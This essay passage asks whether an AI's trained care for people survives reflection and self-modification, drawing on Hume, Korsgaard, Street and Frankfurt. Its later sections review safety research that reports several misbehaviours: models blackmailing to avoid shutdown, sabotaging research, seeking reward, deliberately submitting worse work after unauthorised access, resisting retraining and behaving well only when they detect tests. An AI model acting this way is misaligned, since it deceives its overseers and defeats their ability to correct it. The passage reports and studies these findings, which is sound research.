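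Letting the system do everything could harm people even if the system never leaves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people would lose the knowledge needed to run their own civilisation, which he calls enfeeblement. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks they would lose something more basic, the ability to care about anything themselves. He argues that people keep this ability only by using it, for instance when they put a vague worry into words or commit to a project that may fail. A system that did these things for them would therefore be catering to them rather than caring for them.

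Rousse's prediction is hard to test, and many people with servants have cared passionately about things. But dependence also carries a practical risk, because people who can no longer manage without a system are poorly placed to object when it reinterprets their welfare.

With a superintelligent carer, independence can still mean that people run their own lives. A woman may depend on her doctor for insulin and on engineers for electricity, and still decide where to live and whom to marry. But people can't catch up with a superintelligence as a child catches up with its mother. Human care doesn't always lead to that kind of independence either, since someone in a hospice will not get better.

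### Care that respects the recipient's judgement

A defender of engineered care can reply that these examples describe bad care. Good parents want their children to think for themselves, and loving someone usually includes taking their opinions seriously. Gopnik similarly writes in a column for the Association for Psychological Science that carers give children room to invent new goals and values. Developers could therefore define care to include respect for people's own judgement, which would rule out sedating the widower or locking him in against his will.

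This is a good reply, but developers would have to build that respect into the system's goal. A system might treat the widower's choice only as evidence about his welfare. It would then listen to him while it was unsure what was good for him, and stop once it was confident it knew better. For the respect to last, his choice would have to count even when the system thought he was mistaken.

The system would also need limits on how it influenced his judgement. Otherwise it could get his agreement by spending months persuading him that he had never liked going out. Parents shape their children's values too, so a ban on all influence would be impossible. A workable rule would probably have to forbid deception and pressure, and let him hear from people who disagreed with the system.

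An AI would sometimes still have to overrule the person it cares for, who might be delirious with fever or gambling away the rent. Christian lists several grounds on which a carer might refuse someone, including what the person's future self would want and which of their conflicting goals is the higher one. The gambler may wish he didn't want to gamble, and if he asked the AI on a good day to stop him on a bad one, it would be following his own judgement when it did. Other cases are harder, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) leaves open when an AI may resist someone's stated preferences and who has the standing to define flourishing. An AI allowed to overrule people whenever they were irrational could gradually widen its idea of irrationality until it included any disagreement.

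Learning could also change what respect means. As the system came to know the widower better, it might decide that predicting his answer was as good as asking him. Even if its predictions were 99% accurate, it would get about ten of every thousand decisions wrong, and he would have no chance to correct those mistakes beforehand.

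## Could reflection give an AI good reasons to stop caring?

A system might know exactly who its patients are and what would help them, and still ask why it should help. Suppose it finds a planning document showing that its developers trained it to care because a caring system would be safer to own and easier to sell. Its knowledge of its patients hasn't changed, but it now knows why its developers gave it the motive to help, and it might conclude that it has no reason to act on that motive.

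The formal case for goal preservation doesn't address this question, because it takes the agent's present values as given. An agent that reflects can ask whether it should have those values.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard discusses a human version of the problem in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992). In the early eighteenth century, Bernard Mandeville suggested, with some irony, that politicians invented virtue to control people. Korsgaard accepts that this might reasonably explain how moral practices arose, but objects that people who believed it would no longer feel bound by those practices, since nobody gives up what they most want just because a politician would like them to be docile.

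### A motive that examines itself

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume traced moral judgement to sympathy, through which other people's pleasure and pain affect us. He thought that morality would survive reflection on this origin, and that the moral sense "must certainly acquire new force" when we examine the origin and approve of it.

Korsgaard turns this into a general test, which a faculty passes if it approves of itself and its own workings. On Hume's account of belief, reasoning fails this test, because the more we ask whether our reasoning is reliable, the less convinced we feel of anything. The moral sense, by contrast, becomes stronger when we reflect on it. In the wider method, which Korsgaard calls reflective endorsement, we ask whether we have reason to be glad of our moral feelings and to let them govern us, rather than whether they are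 true.

A system with a care drive could easily pass Hume's test. It would ask whether it is good that something watches over old people at night, think of the woman it found on her bathroom floor, and approve. But a cruel system might pass too. Hume's older contemporary Francis Hutcheson considered the objection that we approve of a moral sense that favours kindness and would deplore one that favoured malice. A system with a malicious moral sense would presumably approve of it just as strongly.

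Hutcheson replied that we can judge the moral sense only from the points of view we have, which are those of the moral sense itself, benevolence and self-interest. Hume accordingly argued that virtue also serves our own interests, because kind feelings are pleasant and make other people like us. He admitted that a "sensible knave" might profit from an occasional injustice that nobody would discover. Korsgaard reads Hume as answering that other people's feelings are contagious, so the knave would despise himself just from knowing how they would see him.

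An AI system may take no pleasure in kindness, and human contempt may not affect it. Hume wrote in 1751 that if we lived among rational creatures too weak to resist us, humanity would require us to treat them gently, but the rules of justice would not strictly bind us. People would be in roughly the position of those weaker creatures if they lived alongside a superintelligence. If self-interest gave it no reason to treat them well, their treatment would depend on whether it cared about them.

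Reflection can also remove parts of care. Korsgaard imagines a lawyer who has read Hume. The lawyer's rich client has died and left his money to medical research, but she finds a later, valid will that leaves it all to a worthless nephew. She would hate herself for destroying that will. But she knows that, according to Hume, she disapproves of such acts because of their usual effects, and she believes this one would do only good. Her feeling now seems poorly grounded, and Korsgaard thinks the lawyer would cure herself of it if she could.

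An AI system might be able to edit its own drives after reflecting on them. Suppose it is reluctant to lie to patients, and one of them is dreading a biopsy result. The system concludes that it is reluctant because lies usually damage trust, decides that lying to this patient would not, and removes the reluctance for similar cases. After a few hundred such edits, it would still care about patients' welfare, but it would tell them whatever it thought best for them, so they could no longer rely on what it said.

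Korsgaard doesn't think the lawyer can stop there. If disapproval is no reason to act unless she endorses it, neither is her new inclination to do whatever is useful. Korsgaard then turns to Immanuel Kant, who held that an agent must ask whether it could will acting on each impulse as a law. She adds that whom the law covers depends on how the agent sees itself, not on this test. An egoist makes laws for her own interests, and someone who thinks of herself first as a member of a family makes them for the family. Similarly, a system that saw itself as a carer would treat a patient's distress as a reason to act, while one that saw itself as a researcher with some nursing duties might treat it as an interruption.

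### Can an explanation discredit a motive?

A debunking argument is an attempt to discredit a judgement or motive by explaining how it arose. Suppose a man believes that his town has the purest water in the country, and then learns that a bottling company paid his school to teach this. The company would have paid whether or not the claim was true, so his belief is no evidence about the water. He may still be right, but he needs some other reason to think so.

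Korsgaard applies a similar explanation to morality in a passage that Holloway Quarterly's *Normativity and Motivation* (2017) quotes. She imagines a proven theory that moral feelings are instincts that preserve the species and are as powerful as the urge to defend our children. The theory would explain why people make sacrifices. But someone hiding Jews, with Nazis at the door, might ask why she should risk death to preserve the species that produced the Nazis. For her, explaining the motive isn't enough to justify acting on it.

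The philosopher Sharon Street gives the best-known version of the argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone values or would value after reflection. She lists judgements that people in most cultures make, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. We would expect people to make these judgements if natural selection had shaped what they value. She suggests that if humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might often feel that circumstances called for killing another man's children, and our considered moral views would be different too.

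Realists then have to say how evolution is related to the truth about value. If there is no relation, Street argues, our judgements are like a boat that sets out for Bermuda but goes wherever the wind and tides take it, and could arrive only by luck. Realists may instead say that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise the truth about value. Street thinks this is bad science, because there is a simpler explanation: creatures that felt moved to feed their young left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not it was independently true that the young mattered.

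One objection is that people can reflect on the values evolution gave them and correct them. Street replies that we can only assess some of our values by using others. If all of them have the same tainted origin, we are assessing contaminated values with "contaminated tools".

On the view she prefers, things still matter, but their value depends on what creatures value. Our children's lives are valuable because we judge them to be and because that judgement holds up when we check it against our other values. Her argument therefore undermines parental love only if that love needs to be justified by a fact that would be true no matter what anyone valued.

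Street says that any cause of our values could raise the same problem if it influences them extensively and explains them better than the truth does. AI training could meet both conditions. A system might answer that the truth did influence its values, because its developers saw that people matter and made it care for that reason. But natural selection shaped the developers' judgement, so a realist system would have to argue that the truth influenced their judgement too.

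### Replies to the debunking argument

Parents who read about kin selection don't usually love their children any less. Harry Frankfurt's account of love may explain why. He holds that a child has special value for its parents because they love it, so their love doesn't rest on a belief about the child's value that biology could refute.

Parents may also never ask whether they should go on loving their children. Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks Korsgaard why the reflecting self has to decide anything, instead of passively observing what the rest of the self believes and does. Most parents probably just observe their love. A system whose job included auditing its own code might have to decide whether to keep caring.

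Unlike natural selection, though, developers have plans. A man might work late for years because his managers tell him that the firm is a family, then find a memo showing that they encouraged this feeling so that staff would accept low pay. He would probably soon lose his loyalty to the firm. But a woman who learned at thirty that her parents raised her to be kind mostly because kind children are less trouble would probably be annoyed with them and go on being kind.

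The man was loyal because he believed the firm cared about him, and the memo showed that this belief was false. The woman's kindness is a response to what happens to other people, whatever her parents' motives were. A care drive directed at people for their own sake is more like her kindness, so the planning document would give the system no direct reason to stop caring. It might give one if the system had learned to care in return for something its developers never meant to give.

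The document could even improve the system's care. If the developers wanted a product that sold well, training may have rewarded the system for making lonely customers depend on it. A system that really cared about those customers would want to know this, and might start encouraging them to call their friends.

The other main reply is that the system's remaining values have no better origin. If it ignores every motive that training gave it, it must ignore its interest in research and its dislike of being used as well as its care. It would then have no reason to prefer a life without patients. Its standards of evidence came from training too. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, a 2011 Harvard University seminar handout, describes a common response to Street's argument, that it would also defeat realism about reasons for belief. Her critics consider that absurd,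 but Street thinks her argument probably extends that far.

This reply works well against a system that distrusts everything, but less well against one that distrusts selectively. Developers can train mathematical ability by checking answers against correct ones, whereas they often train kindness by asking people which response they prefer. A system could therefore reasonably trust its mathematics more than its care. But mathematics alone can't determine what the system should do. To give up its patients for research, it must value research, and it has no better grounds for valuing research than for caring about its patients. The origin of its care gives it a reason to stop caring only if it has some other value with better grounds, and the most plausible candidate is impartial morality.

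### Impartial reasons against special care

When Jeremy Bentham read Hume's *Treatise*, he said he felt "as if the scales had fallen from my eyes". Hume had described many virtues, most of which were useful to someone, and Bentham concluded that usefulness was the test of them all. He became a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the happiness they produce and counts everyone's happiness equally. According to Moral Apologetics' *Transcending our Evolutionary Situation without God*, the psychologist Joshua Greene thinks that people who see how evolution produced their rival moralities should move beyond them to utilitarianism, because happiness is the one measure of value that all groups share.

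On this view, evolutionary explanations discredit a mother's preference for her own child but not concern for happiness. But Street's argument gives Greene less support than he needs. If evolution has distorted our values, it has also distorted the ones we use to argue for impartiality, and Greene would have to show why those are an exception.

But a caring system could reach the same view without any debunking. Suppose it helps an old man in its care home because he suffers when he is alone. Other people suffer just as much, so it has the same reason to help them. If the system has 1,000 hours a week to divide among 100 residents, each gets ten hours. If it divides that time equally among 10,000 people, each gets six minutes.

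The residents could fairly call this a loss. Frankfurt's kind of love, as The New York Sun's *Contemplating the Philosophy of Love* describes it, is involuntary and particular and allows no substitutes, so parents can't replace one child with another. Frankfurt (2001) opens *Some Mysteries of Love* by asking whether such favouritism can be reasonable or whether impartial principles must always guide us. Bernard Williams described a man who can rescue only one of two people, one of them his wife. If the man has to consult a moral principle before choosing her, Williams said, he has "one thought too many". A resident whose care had to pass an impartial calculation every week might feel much as the wife would. The calculation could also count against people as a whole. Humans keep tens of billions of farm animals, often in miserable conditions, and a system that gave animals' suffering equal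 weight might decide that people were the problem.

A defender of wider care can reply that the system hasn't stopped caring about anyone. A mother with a second baby has less time for her first, but she loves that child as much as before. Most people also think it was progress when their ancestors came to care about slaves and foreigners. And a system that cared only about its own company's customers could be very dangerous to everyone else.

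I would call it a loss of care when a system treats people as interchangeable, but not merely when it divides its attention among more of them. A father of two doesn't give one of his daughters to a couple who would enjoy her more. If a system would let one resident die whenever the same effort could do slightly more good elsewhere, that resident can no longer rely on it, however much it cares about people in general.

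Utilitarians themselves often defend special care, arguing that children do best when someone in particular loves them and knows what they need. But this defence relies partly on human limits. No mother can know ten thousand children well, though an AI system perhaps could. The more people it could know that well, the weaker this reason for favouring a few would be.

### The mother who cannot give up her child

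Someone may accept an argument against caring for a particular person and still be unable to act on it. Frankfurt's *On the Necessity of Ideals* (1999) describes a mother who concludes, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. She decides to do it, but when the moment comes, she finds that she can't, although she hasn't changed her mind about the reasons.

Frankfurt calls this kind of constraint a volitional necessity, and says that the act is unthinkable for her. He distinguishes it from an unwilling addict's craving. *Book Review*, a LessWrong post about Frankfurt's essays, explains that someone under a volitional necessity doesn't usually feel that her will has been overcome, because the compulsion is her own will or is at least compatible with it. In Frankfurt's full account, she is also unwilling to become someone who could do the act.

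The mother's inability to hand over her child is only a limit on her will. It stops her from doing what she has concluded, after careful thought, that she should do, as a fear of heights might stop someone who had decided to cross a bridge. Her unwillingness to be a different kind of mother is much closer to reflective stability.

Frankfurt describes a mother who judges that she should give up her child for adoption but finds that she can't. Suppose a doctor offers her a pill that would let her sign the adoption papers calmly. If she takes it, she felt a strong pull towards her child but didn't value that pull enough to protect it. If she refuses because she doesn't want to be able to part with her child, her love is reflectively stable, even though it conflicts with her judgement about the adoption. Frankfurt's story doesn't include this choice, so we can't tell from her inability to give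 up the child whether she would take the pill.

An AI system that can edit its will always has something like the pill available. If it can't bring itself to abandon a patient, it can first remove whatever is stopping it and then abandon him. A volitional necessity protects him only if it also covers the edit, so that the system finds it unthinkable to become able to abandon him. Adding an inhibition against the edit would work no better than the nausea that Omohundro imagined, because the system has to not want to make the change.

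Frankfurt argues that if people could choose anything at all, including what to care about, their decisions would be arbitrary and their wills too empty to be really their own. An AI with complete control over its motives might therefore keep a few of them fixed so that it had some basis for choosing. But this gives it no reason to keep the ones about people in particular. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* disputes Frankfurt's argument and defends the idea that someone can come to care autonomously without discovering any limits on what they can choose. If that is right, the AI could go on caring about people without being bound to, but it could also stop.

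### What realists and Humeans should expect

Realists and followers of Hume disagree about where reflection would lead a very intelligent agent. Humeans think that reasoning shows an agent how to get what it cares about, but can't by itself give it something to care about. Bostrom similarly concluded that an AI with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Realists think there are facts about value that an agent could discover, but they disagree among themselves about whether discovering one would motivate it to act.

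| View | If developers trained the system to care | If they trained it to be indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Realist who thinks that knowing the good moves an agent | It keeps, widens or drops its care, as the moral truth requires | It comes to care as much as the truth requires |
| Realist who thinks that knowledge may leave an agent unmoved | It may learn the truth and behave as before | It may learn that it ought to care and still not do so |
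| Humean | It keeps its care if the care fits its other values | It stays indifferent unless another value leads it to care |

Only the first view predicts that intelligence would correct a system whose developers had failed to make it care. The other two predict much the same behaviour but describe it differently.

Realists often use suffering as their best example, since it seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street asks us to imagine a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug and comes to enjoy the sensation. It seems odd to insist that he still has a reason to stop it. She concludes that pain is bad partly because the creature feeling it dislikes it. Even if she is wrong, an AI system could know that an old man's pain is bad and do nothing about it, unless that knowledge also motivated it to act.

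Developers risk more by wrongly accepting the first view than by wrongly rejecting it. If they don't train a system to care because they expect it to come to care through reflection, and the Humeans are right, it may never care about anyone. If they do train it to care and the first view is right, they have wasted some effort, and reflection will correct whatever they got wrong.

Bernard Williams's view of convergence suggests a way to think about testing the disagreement. As Korsgaard explains it, investigators with different senses can converge in science because the world guides them. A visitor from Jupiter who heard colours instead of seeing them could still come to agree with us about wavelengths. Williams expected no such convergence in ethics. He thought a society's values were more like a place to live, which can be good or bad for the people who live there but doesn't describe anything.

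Researchers could in principle train several systems to want different things, such as people's welfare, elegant proofs or as many paperclips as possible. They would then give all the systems the same facts and a long time to reflect, without rewarding any moral conclusion, and see whether the systems came to want the same things. If systems that began with no concern for people started helping them even when this set back their original goals, that would count against the Humeans.

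The result would be hard to interpret, though. The systems might agree because they had all learned from the same human books, so at least some of them would need to learn about the world without absorbing human moral opinions. They might also help people only because cooperation was useful to them, so researchers would have to watch what they did once it was no longer useful. If the systems failed to converge, a realist could still say they were not yet intelligent enough.

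## Do today's AI systems keep the caring dispositions they are trained to have?

Nobody has run a long experiment on whether engineered care drives survive reflection and self-modification. But developers train language models to be helpful and avoid harming people, and they have measured how well these dispositions hold up in unfamiliar situations and under further training.

These experiments can show whether training produces a disposition that lasts, but they give little evidence about whether a system that could delete the disposition would do so. Today's models rarely change their own motives. Developers change those motives, often by accident, so researchers mostly observe drift rather than deliberate self-modification. The models also have nothing like a mother's attachment to her child, and a model that refuses to hurt someone may have no concern for that person.

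Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. It then learns to imitate examples of good answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A caring disposition learned in one stage has to survive the later ones.

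### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that models from across the industry, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this. They concluded that Claude 4's training in good behaviour hadn't prepared it for the scenario, because the training consisted mostly of chats, whereas in the scenario the model acted on its own and used software tools. Without relevant training, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, probably including science fiction about dangerous machines. In a similar test, it behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

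The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training and tested it on three fictional dilemmas, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without the extra training, it did so 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas had surprisingly little effect. The researchers then produced new transcripts by instructing the assistant to think about its ethical obligations, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant also behaved well in these transcripts but more often explained why, and training on them worked much better.

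The most efficient training data hardly resembled the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced a dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens, or word fragments) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
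| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training a model on cases similar to those in a test can also make it look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike those it was trained on, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

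Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and explained why the character acted as it did. The researchers don't know which features of the stories mattered.

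Developers should probably teach a system why a patient's welfare matters as well as what to do for the patient. A system that has only learned to call a doctor after a fall may not know what to do when a patient stops eating.

Seven months later, an Anthropic colleague was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and reported which worked best on a limited set of tests, while Lindsey described what often happens. The first attempt by Kutasov and colleagues, which used 10,000 examples of good behaviour, fits Lindsey's description well.

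The effect of the name suggests that a caring disposition might stay narrow because it belongs to a character the model usually plays. The disposition may then weaken when something in the situation takes the model out of that character. Kutasov and colleagues also found that their models gave different answers about what Claude believed and what they themselves believed.

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science and education. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside those fields, and kept these gains under adversarial pressure. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with the open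 model GPT-OSS-20B. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried, perhaps because the training data was not good enough for newer models or because those models had less room to improve.

### Does the disposition survive more training?

A disposition that carries over to new situations can still fade. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues put four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. One version had received only general training beforehand, while the other three had also been trained on documents about the constitution and then on different sets of conversations. After reinforcement learning, these three still did better than the first.

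But this reinforcement learning rewarded the same disposition that the documents encouraged. Most reinforcement learning rewards something else, such as working code, and Kutasov and colleagues don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

Biologists have long known that selection for one trait can change another. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the same mathematics applies to reinforcement learning. Each possible answer has a score, s, for some trait such as flattery or kindness. An update to the model multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor, ω. The change in the average level of the trait is then

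change in trait = Cov(ω, s)

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive if the answers that become more likely tend to have more of the trait, and negative if they tend to have less. This is part of the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970. The full equation has a second term for changes in the score of a given answer, but that term is zero for traits we can judge from the answer alone, since a kind reply is kind whichever version of the model produced it.

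The reward affects the trait only by making some answers more likely than others, and it doesn't appear in the formula. A trait can therefore strengthen or weaken even if no developer considered that trait.

Suppose a system warns about risks to users' privacy in 40% of its attempts at a programming task. The grader checks only whether the code works, and it gives slightly lower scores to attempts with a warning because the system has less room left for the code. If one update makes each attempt with a warning 5% less likely, the share with a warning falls from 40% to 38%. If every later update changes the odds by the same factor, the share will be about 11% after twenty updates, even though nobody has penalised concern for users and the system has never decided to care less about them.

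Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a language model that learned arithmetic from multiple-choice questions, each with a hint from a user. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, but the model earned a reward only for correct answers. They measured how strongly a wrong hint influenced the model's answers, and the formula closely tracked how this form of sycophancy changed during training. The model was tiny by current standards, and agreeing with a hint is much simpler than caring about someone, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the model's size.

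The starting point matters too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cites recent industry reports that most behaviours relevant to safety are already in place before reinforcement learning. Its own experiments showed that a model's behaviour at that stage does help to predict how it will behave later, but that reinforcement learning can dramatically change how common a behaviour is. The best predictions combined two numbers, how often the behaviour appeared beforehand and how much better or worse than the alternatives it scored. In the simplest version, the push that a behaviour gets from each batch of training is proportional to

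share of attempts that show it × their average advantage in score

For the same advantage, training pushes fifty times as hard on a behaviour that appears in half of all attempts as on one that appears in 1%. If a system hardly ever shows concern for people while it is programming, rewarding that concern will therefore do little at first. If concern is common but tends to lower the score, training will reduce it quickly.

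### Selection among copies

Selection can also act on whole systems. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that developers and customers already decide which instances of a model to keep. A training loop may carry the instances that earned a reward into the next round and drop the rest. A customer may give the next job to the instance that finished the last one, while a platform cuts off an instance that breaks a rule. Developers may test agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with an automated scorer that checks only whether they completed the task.

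Suppose a company runs many slightly different versions of a system that answers calls from old people. Some versions ask lonely callers about their week, while others deal with the request and hang up. If the company copies whichever versions handle the most calls, the ones that skip the conversation will spread. The average caller would then receive less care each year, even if every version refused to weaken its own care, as the argument for goal preservation predicts. The company could prevent this by also counting how callers fared, but it would first have to notice the problem.

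### Caring about people or pleasing the grader

A model may behave well because it expects a reward rather than because it cares. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests for this by changing what models believe about their graders. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader rewards.

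The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. If both copies follow the grader, they write in opposite styles. The users' opposing preference matters because a model that only wants to please users might otherwise assume that they like whatever the grader likes.

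The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified each time which of the three the model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Over 14 programming tests, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. When the documents set users against the company's leadership instead, their preferences changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to documents.

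In another test, a model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task and leaders who preferred honesty, and the other set swapped the two preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
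|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint looked more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it believed otherwise. Someone who tested it only under the first belief would have thought training had improved its character. A care system like this might stay with a dying patient all night if it expected a high score for doing so, but leave once it learned that the grader counted only completed tasks.

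Training that directly rewarded cheating had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Højmark and colleagues warn that reward-seeking may be hard to remove, because a model that correctly guesses its grader's preference gives the same answers as one with good motives, which leaves training nothing to penalise.

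In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking, or the o3 result may depend on something specific to OpenAI's training. The o3 checkpoints were also not finished products, and safety training might have changed the result.

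Researchers are trying to predict when training will make reward-seeking more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough.

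Suppose, for example, that a developer can run 10,000 training attempts. If they all involve one kind of task, the model has 10,000 chances to learn a habit that suits that task. If they are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, the model has only 100 chances to learn each task's habit. But working out what the grader rewards is useful in all 10,000 attempts.

Concern for people might also be useful in many kinds of task, so training on varied tasks could strengthen it too. Suppose it raises the score in 60 kinds, makes no difference in 30 and lowers the score in 10. A reward-seeker can act kindly in the 60 and stop in the 10, so it scores higher overall than a system that really cares. A caring system could score about as well only if caring lowered the score in almost no kinds of task.

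Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied training made good behaviour carry over better, but their varied tasks all rewarded harmless behaviour. Varied training strengthens whatever succeeds across the whole set of tasks, so its effect on care depends on what those tasks reward.

### When a model resists correction

Drift might change how a model acts on its values as well as how strong those values are. For example, a model could keep its ethical concerns but stop voicing them and deliberately do bad work on tasks it objects to.

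Models have already done bad work on purpose for other reasons. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

A caring system might do the same for its patients' sake. Suppose a hospital asks it to plan shorter visits, and it predicts that patients will suffer. If it objects, the managers can answer it or change the plan. But if it quietly produces a plan that doesn't work, they may blame the software and never hear about the patients. They also can't correct the system if its objection is mistaken.

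Some models have acted to keep their values from being trained away. This is evidence that goal preservation happens in real systems as well as in theory, and it gives Hinton some support, since a caring system might protect its care in the same way. A model can protect bad values just as well, which is a problem because developers usually correct a model's values by retraining it, and a model that resists may prevent the correction without their knowing.

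In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) says Claude 3 Opus is probably his favourite model despite its resistance to training. He calls the choice between what it would want after ideal reflection and what a typical person would want "a pretty close call", and says he would probably pick Claude. He remains very worried about future models. This is one researcher's judgement rather than an experimental result, but it shows why resistance to training is hard to assess. Whether we should be glad of it depends on the model's values, which we can't yet inspect reliably.

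Selected examples from *Teaching Claude Why* suggest that developers can train a model both to behave better and to accept decisions that go against its current goals. Before the extra training, models that chose blackmail often reasoned that being shut down would stop them from achieving their goal. After training on advice to users, one model reasoned that the company's new leaders were entitled to different priorities, even though these conflicted with its own goals, and that it therefore had no right to resist by unethical means.

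### Can a model pass its care on?

Few experiments let a model choose its own values or those of its successor, but models have already trained other models to behave better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained another model for about half an hour and used the test results to improve the method.

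The agents' best methods substantially reduced the problems and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. A caring system may therefore soon have the skill to make its successor care, if it wants to. But people chose the problems and the tests in this study, so the agents' success is little evidence of what they would have taught a successor if they had chosen for themselves.

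The training data in *Teaching Claude Why* came partly from Claude itself. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the dilemmas, drafted the advice and then rewrote that advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Models trained on the final version misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% for models trained without the last rewrite. The researchers didn't use the more capable Claude Opus 4, because it was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove.

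A model that helps train another can also pass on its blind spots without any bad intention. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training examples with a preference model, which scores answers by what people are likely to prefer. This worked even less well than the 10,000 plain examples. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor idea of how an AI should behave in these situations. A caring system that tries hard to pass on its care could likewise pass on its misunderstanding of what people need.

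### Models that know they are being tested

All of these results depend on models behaving in tests as they would elsewhere, but a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents partly because capable models often recognise simpler methods as tests. When the researchers stated a grader's preference in the instructions, some models suspected that they were being tested. GPT-5.5, for example, submitted code in the style users preferred because it thought the conflict between grader and users was a test.

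Researchers can partly suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested by altering its internal activity while it works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in ordinary testing, but it misbehaved about 8% of the time when this awareness was partly suppressed. The alteration may also disturb the model's judgement, so 8% isn't a clean estimate of how often it would misbehave when it thought nobody was testing it. But the model clearly scored zero in ordinary testing partly because it suspected a test.

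Training can make the problem worse. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that language models can learn the shortcut of appearing safe only in situations that look like tests. This shortcut may become more common while a model's normal score stays the same or rises, and some shortcuts become harder to remove once learned.

Reading a model's written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring a model's internal activity can catch some of what the text leaves out. According to Højmark and colleagues, one such monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even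 when neither the instructions nor the model's text mentioned grading.

The most informative test of an AI system's caring disposition would leave it in charge of a vulnerable person when it could gain from neglecting them and nobody seemed to be watching. No responsible developer would do this with a real person, so researchers have to invent one. But the more carefully they construct the scenario, the more it may resemble the invented dilemmas that models have already learned to recognise.

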